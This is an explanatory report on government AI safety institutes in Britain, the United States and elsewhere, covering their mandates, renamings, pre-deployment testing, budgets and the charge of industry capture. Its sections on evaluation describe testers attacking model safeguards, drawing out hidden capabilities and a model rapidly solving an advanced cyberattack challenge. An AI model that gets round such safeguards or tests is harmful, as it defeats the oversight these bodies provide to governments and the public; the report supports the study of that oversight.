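# Government AI Safety Institutes: Their Budgets, Their Mandates and the Charge That They Serve the Industry

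## What government AI safety institutes are and what they may do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. The United States announced its own in the same week, and by 2026 about a dozen governments had an institute or something close to one. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The staff try to find out what a model could help a person do, such as break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and how easily that person could get round the developer's safeguards. They report their findings to the developer and to their own ministers.

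Critics accuse these institutes of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees rather than those of the public. This can happen without bribery or intent, since a body that relies on companies for information, access or staff may drift towards their view. The term fits a little loosely here because almost none of the institutes regulate anyone, but they can still serve the industry through what they choose to test and publish.

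### Why governments wanted their own testers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments learned what it could do at about the same time as everybody else. A year later, the British science minister admitted to having been surprised and called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

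The surprise arose because a ministry had only the finished product and the company's claims about it. A developer can test a model for months before release, and it holds the version without safeguards, the training data and the records of what went wrong during development. The new institute's mission, as stated in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute* overview, was therefore to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. The UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said more bluntly that developers should not be "marking their own homework" on safety.

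A government can pass a law that makes AI companies disclose what they know, or it can hire people who understand the technology and ask to see the models. Most governments chose the second. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted in its analysis *Safety first?* that outside the European Union and China governments had so far made no binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had set up institutes instead. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the UK institute access to their newest models before release. This is called voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and may withhold. Governments therefore gained expertise but left the decision about access to the companies, and most of the later argument about the institutes stems from that choice.

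### The British line: from taskforce to security institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government had created earlier in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Sunak announced the change on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the UK institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. Policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology remained responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute therefore had no mandate to promote AI when it was founded, although the department it belonged to did.

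The UK government promised that its institute would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. Ministers said the institute might also supply regulators with tools, such as one that would analyse training data for bias. Hogarth (2024) reported that by February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing.

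On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The abbreviation AISI stayed the same, which has caused confusion since. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the line critics have quoted most. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, whose first subjects included AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also gained closer ties with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security agencies.

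The renaming removed bias as a subject but left the rest of the institute's work mostly unchanged. Kyle said that the work would stay the same, and Hogarth said that the focus had been on security from the start. Neither remark fits the 2023 press release very well, since it explicitly included bias. It did not mention freedom of speech, so that half of the famous sentence ruled out something the launch announcement had never claimed. Some of the social research continued. In its own account of its work as of June 2026, the AI Security Institute listed research into how AI systems could influence people's views and how society can absorb the technology, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards and loss of control. It did not list bias.

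The UK institute has three standing tasks: testing models, informing ministers and allied governments, and funding or conducting research into remedies. An example of the second task became public on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The same day, the institute posted the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell, then its directors. The institute is a directorate of the science department, according to its website, and has no separate legal existence, so ministers can redirect it in a speech, as Kyle did.

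### The American line: one body, three names

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and does not regulate AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the institute's original job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

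The Trump administration kept the office and rewrote its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The new centre would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research. Under that heading the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it six tasks:

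- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
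- look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad.

The last task matters most for the question of capture. The centre is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The same office therefore examines the companies' models for danger and argues against foreign rules that would bind those companies. These duties need not always conflict, but they would if the centre found a danger that a foreign regulator had cited as its reason for acting.

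The centre kept much of its original role. It still tests models, relies on voluntary agreements and runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Britain and the United States both shortened the list of harms when they renamed their institutes, but the United States also gave its testers duties towards the industry.

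The third name reflects a change in vocabulary. In late September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. (Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, so the order adds some confusion.) By 12 October news agencies were using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November 2026 the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page had the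 six tasks of June 2025, including the clause on foreign regulation, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would matter because Lutnick was able to change the office's purpose with only a press statement.

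### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the developer releases it. The British and American institutes follow much the same sequence, though the details differ, and they have also tested models together.

An institute's work with a developer begins with an agreement. In Britain, more detailed partnerships followed the promises of 2023. The AI Security Institute announced one with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day that the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. An executive order of 2 June 2026 then told agencies to draw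 up a common framework. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

Next the developer gives the testers access to the model, often in a form that the public never gets. Companies frequently give the US centre versions with weaker safeguards or none. If a model refuses a request for help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the refusal works, but very little about what the model could do if somebody got past it. Staff need to test the safeguards separately, by trying to break them while they are switched on.

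Access can also stop. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute, and access resumed only after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Testers do not need a company's consent to evaluate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The US centre evaluated one of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST, and the UK institute has tested it too. Testers therefore depend on companies' goodwill only for closed models, which are what most of the leading American companies sell.

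In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute described studies of "counterfactual impact", which measure how much more a malicious person can do with a model than without it. It also described tests of agents, which are systems that plan and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. To test cyber skills, the testers build simulated networks and see how far a model gets through a multi-step attack. The American work concentrates on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, where experts from other agencies can take part.

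The hard part is drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that fails with a poor prompt may succeed with a better one, so a failure proves little until testers have made a proper attempt at elicitation. A small team can do only a limited amount of this in 30 days.

The results then go to the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings are for strengthening safeguards together with the companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The company decides whether to fix them, and NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements". The trade association techUK (2024) explained the British position that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations do not certify a system as safe or unsafe, and that the developer decides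 whether to release it.

The public sees only part of the institutes' work. TechUK wrote that the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish parts of its results with limits on proprietary or security-sensitive information. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but a captured body would give the same ones, and an outsider cannot easily tell the difference from the published part alone. In the United States the published part has become very small. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

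In late 2026, for example, OpenAI gave the UK institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual barriers against cyberattacks. The testers set it their most advanced cyber challenge, which they had expected to use for several months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, as TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards and asked for extra vetting from anyone who wanted wider access. The institute briefed the prime minister before his statement of 30 November and published its findings the next day, about two weeks after the release. The public therefore learned of the danger only after the model was on sale, though OpenAI had known in time to act on it. It is unclear from the published account whether OpenAI tightened the safeguards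 because of the institute's tests or would have done so anyway.

### The main bodies compared

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change that. The US centre has no such power either. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory for certain models, but MeriTalk reports that the bill would give the right of access to the National Security Agency and leave the Commerce Department to write the rules.

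Institutes elsewhere follow a similar pattern, with one large exception, the EU AI Office. The list below includes it because it belongs to the same international network and evaluates the same models, but it is a regulator with enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. The dates given are for launch or first announcement.

| Body | Date | Host | Main tasks | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
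| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023; present name since February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests before and after release; advice to ministers; research and grants | None; voluntary access |
| US centre (CAISSI) | November 2023; new names in June 2025 and autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce | National security tests; voluntary standards; assessment of foreign models | None; voluntary agreements |
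| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Supervision of general-purpose models; codes of practice | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Evaluation guides and standards | None at founding |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | Research on testing methods | None at founding |
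| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Evaluation and safety research | None at founding |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Safety research, in part through grants | None at founding |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Coordination of existing state laboratories and agencies | None of its own at founding |
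| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research through a network of universities and other partners | None at founding |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single ministry; an association of universities and research institutes | Research exchange and representation abroad | None of its own; ministries regulate AI separately |
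| Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing and advice to government and regulators | None at founding |

Most of these bodies answer to a ministry for science, industry or commerce, which usually also has the job of helping the national AI sector grow. France is the partial exception, because its defence secretariat takes the lead. The official who sets an institute's priorities therefore often has to consider the sector's growth as well, though a shared host does not prove that industry has captured the institute.

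A country whose institute is listed without powers in the table may still have strict AI law. China's association has no authority over developers, but other Chinese offices enforce binding rules on AI. In Britain and the United States, institutes without powers have so far had to substitute for such law.

### The international network

Eight of the countries in the table work with the European Union and Kenya in a network that began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. The members chose four areas of work: research on risks, common practices for testing (with joint exercises), shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion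 of countries at all levels of development. The statement is not binding. It mostly describes what members "plan" or "intend" to do, and most of its promises are qualified by "as appropriate".

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the network's long-term priorities. It also presented public trust as a route to wider adoption of AI. The British institute, the American centre and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names within a year, though the Canadian, Japanese, Korean, Singaporean and Australian bodies still use it.

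The network's main output so far is guidance on how to test AI models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide to best practice, which members completed when they met in Seoul in 2026. The guide covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable between evaluators, draw out a model's full ability and keep usable records. It is for governments and for third-party evaluators, the private firms and charities that do similar testing.

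Three members also published essays on open problems. In one, which bears directly on whether outsiders can check an institute's work, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their aims and methods. They should withhold only what could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data, such as test questions on weapons or working tricks for defeating safeguards. The early British case for secrecy was broader because it also covered proprietary information. Members can still publish as little as they like under the Canadian essay.

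## What the institutes cost, and what is spent around them

The UK institute has more money than any other government agency that regularly tests the newest AI models, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. Ministers had planned to give it only £60 million a year until they added to that in October 2026. The US centre had about $11 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Almost any public budget looks tiny next to the companies' spending, so it is more useful to ask what the institutes need to buy and whether these sums will cover it.

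### What Britain pays

Sources give several funding totals for the UK institute, and they cover different periods. The oldest is the £100 million that Sunak's government promised in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute. This was start-up funding, not an annual budget.

The £240 million came from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. It was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI in Britain, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The science department (DSIT) then allotted the institute £60 million in each of the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 in its research plans.

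The same table has an earlier entry of £66 million. Mint reported the £240 million together with an annual budget of about £66 million, but four years at £66 million would come to £264 million. DSIT's totals cover only the four years from 2026/27, so the £66 million must be for 2025/26 and not part of the £240 million. Under these plans, the institute's budget fell by £6 million, or 9 per cent, in April 2026 and was then to stay flat in cash terms until 2030. Actual spending may differ.

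In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The promise came on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. Neither the Treasury nor AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, gave a period for the money. By contrast, the Treasury said that the AI Economics Institute, a new body that studies AI's effect on jobs and growth, will get £23 million over three years.

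If the extra £120 million also lasts three years, it adds £40 million a year and raises the institute's funding to £100 million a year, two-thirds more than the old plan. Over four years it would add £30 million a year. The £360 million total reported in the press is the new £120 million plus the £240 million of 2025, so it excludes the £66 million for 2025/26 and the start-up money.

| Figure | What it covers | Per year |
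|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Start-up money promised in 2023 | Not an annual figure |
| £66 million | Plan for 2025/26 | £66 million |
| £240 million | Plan for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million |
| £120 million | Addition announced in October 2026 | £40 million over three years, £30 million over four |
| £360 million | The £240 million plus the £120 million | £90 million on average, if both run out in 2030 |

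The institute may lose a small part of the increase. Research counts as capital spending in the national accounts, and the government is cutting departments' capital budgets to pay for defence. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) puts the cuts at 2 per cent in each of the three financial years up to 2030. If the institute bore its full share, it would lose about £1.2 million of its £60 million a year. Coe also quotes Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of a department known as BIST, who said that part of the defence money had to come from the budget of the "former" science department. The institute's spending after 2026 will therefore probably appear in a different set of accounts.

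techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says that more money for the institute was among the technology trade association's requests before the Budget. It calls the increase "a welcome win" and praises the institute's technical expertise and influence abroad. This endorsement is weak evidence of capture, because an industry might support a competent tester that finds faults before customers or criminals do as readily as it would support a body it had captured. It does rule out the idea that the industry as a whole wants the institute underfunded.

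Some of the institute's budget pays for outside research rather than its own tests. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund to support at least 25 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each (DSIT, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*). It also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million (DSIT, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but its backers included other governments, charities and companies, so the whole sum cannot be counted against the institute's budget.

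### What the United States pays

Congress handles federal spending in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits an agency to spend up to a certain sum on a purpose, and an appropriation is the law that provides the money. An agency can have an authorisation for years and receive much less than the authorised sum, or nothing. The President's budget request comes earlier and is not binding. A markup is a committee's amended draft of a spending bill, which both chambers still have to agree on.

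For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for work on AI, including $10 million for the centre. In *NIST Budget Update*, a slide presentation of 16 June 2026, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put the centre's budget at $11.0 million, without explaining the extra million, and said that NIST had requested $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. The comparisons below use the $11 million figure, but the difference has little effect on them.

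The centre was one of the few parts of NIST that the White House wanted to expand. It requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million, or 155 per cent, while proposing to shrink the rest of the agency. NIST had $1,183.9 million in fiscal 2026, excluding earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular local projects. The request for 2027 was $854.0 million, or 28 per cent less. Much of that cut came from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme, but the laboratories would also have lost 14 per cent.

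The House markup kept the manufacturing programme and gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the President's $729.2 million. Gates and Szakal listed no separate sum for the centre under the House version, so the laboratory total may or may not include the centre's $17 million rise. If NIST funded the rise from that total, funding for everything else in the laboratories would fall from $832.9 million to $697.4 million, a cut of 16 per cent. The Senate had not finished its version when they spoke.

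Only part of the $28 million request was for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and for studying Chinese models and their vulnerabilities. Another part was for speeding up innovation and spreading American AI abroad, in line with the President's AI Action Plan. Gates and Szakal did not say how much was meant for each purpose.

One pending bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, about nine times its 2026 budget, and Obernolte's bill, also pending, would authorise funding too. Neither would provide any money without an appropriation. The same Congress allowed the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the House markup gave NIST's laboratories as a whole less than they had that year. An authorisation of $100 million would still give the centre's supporters a figure to cite in later budget rounds.

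At the October 2026 exchange rate in Reid's article (£100 million to about $134 million), the UK institute's £60 million was worth about $80 million, roughly seven times the US centre's budget. If Congress funds the full request for 2027, the UK figure will be about three times the US one, excluding Britain's extra £120 million. Adding £40 million of that a year would give the UK institute about $134 million, close to five times the US centre's budget.

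These ratios somewhat overstate the difference in testing capacity. The US centre borrows experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and those agencies pay them. The $11 million would also exclude classified work done in another agency's laboratory. The UK institute works with security agencies too, but it does more of its research itself and gives grants to outsiders, so it needs a larger budget.

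### Smaller institutes and staff numbers

The other institutes are harder to compare because several share money and staff with a larger host. A total for the French body, for instance, would mostly cover funding for its coordinators, while a total for all the state laboratories it coordinates would include work unrelated to AI safety. Canada's institute is simpler to compare because the 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million for it over five years, or C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the US centre gets.

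Governments say less about staff than about money. Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers at Britain's institute in February 2024, when it was three months old, so the figure is not a reliable guide to its size in 2026. A headcount would also give equal weight to people who do quite different jobs, such as a grants officer, a chemist on loan for a month and an engineer who builds cyber tests.

### How the budgets compare with other public spending

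The closest comparison for the UK institute's £240 million is other public funding for AI research over the same four years. UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder, says it has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030. The US centre's host, NIST, had a total budget of $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. The UK institute's host, DSIT, had a capital budget of about £14.5 billion for 2025/26, according to a UK Parliament document.

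| Institute's budget | Compared with | Institute's budget as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| UK: £240 million, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | UKRI's AI funding, £1.6 billion over the same years | 15% |
| UK: £240 million, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | National Measurement System, £558 million over the same years | 43% |
| UK: £240 million, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, £2 billion | 12% |
| UK: £66 million, 2025/26 | DSIT's capital budget, £14.5 billion | 0.5% |
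| US: $11 million, fiscal 2026 | NIST's whole budget, $1,847.1 million | 0.6% |
| US: $11 million, fiscal 2026 | NIST without earmarks, $1,183.9 million | 0.9% |
| US: $11 million, fiscal 2026 | NIST's laboratory programmes, $843.9 million | 1.3% |

At 15 per cent, the UK institute gets about £1 for every £6.70 that UKRI directs at AI, a respectable share for a body with a narrow job. If all of the extra £120 million arrives by 2030, the figure rises to 22.5 per cent. The ratio does not measure safety spending against promotion, because UKRI lists "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" among its six priorities and is one of the backers of the Alignment Project. It also pays for doctoral training, drug discovery and a supercomputer in Cambridge. The £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI carries out for the department and may still change, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK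 at forefront of science* (2026). Adding UKRI's money to the £2 billion of the action plan would count the expansion of the AI Research Resource, a public computing service for researchers, twice.

The National Measurement System maintains the standards that British laboratories and factories measure against, which is part of what NIST does in the United States. It gets a little over twice as much as the UK institute, although it covers every field from length to radiation. British ministers have clearly decided that testing AI deserves substantial funding by the standards of public science. Another Treasury decision, made the year after the UK institute opened, fits this view. In March 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for data science and AI, received a new package of £50 million over five years, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track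 to becoming science and technology superpower*. That is £10 million a year, a sixth of what the UK institute would later get, though the Turing Institute has other income.

The American percentages are much lower with any denominator. The $1.85 billion is the worst choice because $663 million of it is earmarks, some for local construction, that NIST could not have spent on testing AI. The laboratory budget is the fairest, and the centre's share of it is still only 1.3 per cent. NIST's 2027 request includes $5.5 million for emergency repairs and $5.5 million to modernise its elevators, which together equal the centre's 2026 budget. A budget this small makes it hard to describe the US centre as a serious national effort, though it does not show that the centre is unimportant to NIST, a large measurement agency with old buildings and many duties.

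The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI firms, has up to £500 million, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. That is about twice the institute's planned four-year budget. Healey's Budget in October 2026 added £140 million for the unit and its procurement scheme and £120 million for the institute, a fairly even split between backing British companies that build AI and testing the technology. The comparison is rough, because the unit buys stakes and products while the institute pays salaries, and the sums may cover different periods.

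### Cyber security, defence and the companies

The UK institute's funding also compares reasonably well with that of civil cyber security programmes. Its £240 million is more than the £210 million for the government's cyber action plan, which creates a unit to coordinate the country's cyber efforts, according to TechRepublic's *UK Launches £210M Cyber Action Plan* (2026). In April 2026 the UK government (2026) promised a further £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including among small businesses. That is £30 million a year, or half the institute's old annual plan. The Budget then added £154 million for cyber defences, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported.

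These new programmes add to what the state already spends on cyber security. The intelligence agencies do the much larger permanent work and do not publish a detailed budget for it. HM Treasury's *Spending Review June 2025* (2025) raised the agencies' combined budget by £600 million in real terms, two and a half times the institute's whole four-year allocation. The Budget that gave the institute £120 million also gave the Army £400 million for drones. Testing frontier models is cheap by the standards of national security, though the British and American governments now justify it mainly in those terms.

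In October 2026 the Treasury also started to spread the work over more bodies. TechUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn package, of which the institute's £120 million was 29 per cent. The National AI Biosecurity Initiative got £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in model credits). The rest went to automated cyber defence and a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, which is close to one of the institute's subjects. The institute's budget is therefore an incomplete measure of what Britain spends on the risks of AI, and will become less complete as these bodies open.

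The most quoted comparison is between the institutes' budgets and the companies' spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results. That is about $83 million an hour. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the UK institute's old annual budget in just under an hour and the US centre's in eight minutes.

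The arithmetic is correct, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the tests. Most of the $725 billion pays for data centres and chips that also serve search, advertising and cloud customers, and the four firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models matter most to the testers. An inspector also does not need to spend as much as the business it inspects. The comparison does show that no institute could build its own frontier model to study, even if the American budget were ten times larger. The institutes will still need the companies' permission to study closed models, however much their governments spend.

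The companies' spending on their own safety research would be a fairer measure, but there are no comparable figures for it. Work on safeguards often improves the product as well, so one company could count a project as safety research while another counts a similar one as product development.

### Whether the money is enough for the task

Testing a model mostly takes people, computing and good tests, and a rough estimate of what each costs helps in judging the complaint that the institutes have too little money. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a round number used for illustration, the US centre's $11 million would pay for 44 people and nothing else. The $28 million request would pay for 112, and the UK institute's old plan for about 320. Matching the companies' pay would cost a government far more per employee.

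If ten of them spent 30 days on one model, the longest period of early access in the American framework of 2026, their time would cost about $200,000. Twenty such rounds a year would cost about $4 million. The only public price for computing comes from the UK institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, where a single run through its hardest cyber challenge cost about $50. If testers gave a model 100 tasks of that size and 50 attempts at each, the runs would cost $250,000, or $5 million over twenty rounds.

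On these assumptions the US centre could just about afford its tests. People and computing would take about $9 million of its $11 million, leaving $2 million for voluntary standards, research on Chinese models, representation abroad and everything else in its mandate. It would struggle when companies released models close together, because the $6 million left after spending $5 million on computing would pay for only 24 people, enough for two rounds at once. The UK institute could pay for the same twenty rounds with less than an eighth of its old budget.

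The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Many tasks are much shorter than that cyber challenge, and a company may not charge the testers at all. But agents that work for days could cost far more than $50 a run, and testers may need many more attempts to be sure they have drawn out a model's full ability. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so its budget was clearly large enough for a fair number of tests. Outsiders cannot judge how thorough each one was while the centre publishes so little.

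The complaint is therefore stronger in America than in Britain. With $11 million, the centre can test a few kinds of danger in the main American models, but it has little room for mistakes or for the other five tasks that Lutnick gave it. The $28 million request would ease this considerably, provided NIST spent the increase on testing. A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for anything the British institute fails to do, particularly after October 2026.

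Both institutes also have to pay for writing tests and replacing them as models improve, a cost that this arithmetic leaves out because it does not depend on the number of models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK institute's most advanced cyber challenge in an afternoon. A replacement needs specialists who can build a harder simulated network, check that a solution exists and keep it out of the models' training data. New tests in biology and chemistry may need laboratory experts, or trials with human volunteers to measure how much a model helps them. The faster the models improve, the more often an institute has to replace its tests, so a budget that stays flat until 2030, as Britain's was to do before the October increase, would buy a smaller amount of useful testing each year.

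## The case that the institutes are a public check on the companies

Defenders of the institutes say this money buys a second opinion on AI models from people with no stake in selling them. Rishi Sunak told The New York Times in May 2026 that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", repeating the words his government used in 2023. He called the marking "the job of democratic institutions".

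The case that the institutes are a public check on the companies combines three claims: companies should not judge the safety of their own models, a state cannot regulate models it cannot test, and a cooperative tester sees models earlier than a hostile inspector would. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### What the defenders claim

The argument against self-grading is that companies have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent months and a lot of money on a model wants to release it, so its own report on the model's dangers is weak evidence even if the writers are honest. Some companies now agree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in November 2026 for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

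But this only supports having an outside tester, which could just as well be a private auditor. In July 2026, six members of the US House proposed that auditors accredited by the Commerce Department examine the most powerful models, as The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported. In September, California enacted the first state law on independent auditors of AI products. Defenders of the institutes reply that a state-backed agency has no commercial conflict of interest, an argument made in Mint's *AI oversight*, a column in favour of the UK institute. A private auditor would have such a conflict if the developer chose and paid it, but a much smaller one if the government did.

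Governments can regulate AI companies without testing their models, for example by making them report accidents or pay for damage. But a ministry without testers cannot tell whether a company's account of its model is right, which makes it hard to know whether a new rule is necessary or an old one is working. The AI Security Institute describes its mission in roughly these terms, as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in December 2025 that Britain was learning to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. An institute could help regulators in this way without any power over companies, provided somebody else later used its knowledge to write or enforce a law. Britain does not yet have such a law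 for frontier models, so the knowledge goes mostly into advice and warnings.

The claim about cooperation is easier to test, and the defenders' best example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Indian Express, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. That means the EU AI Office did not get access, even though it has legal powers that the UK institute lacks.

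This fits the idea that companies give a friendly tester access first. But it is only one case, and a regulator's powers usually apply to products on its market, whereas Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. A fairer comparison would need a model that both bodies had the same reason to inspect. The UK institute also lost access for a time that autumn, despite being friendly.

### Who defends them

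Support for the institute in Britain crosses party lines. Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and the Labour governments since 2024 have kept it. Sunak has an interest in the industry because he later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office with the post in mind.

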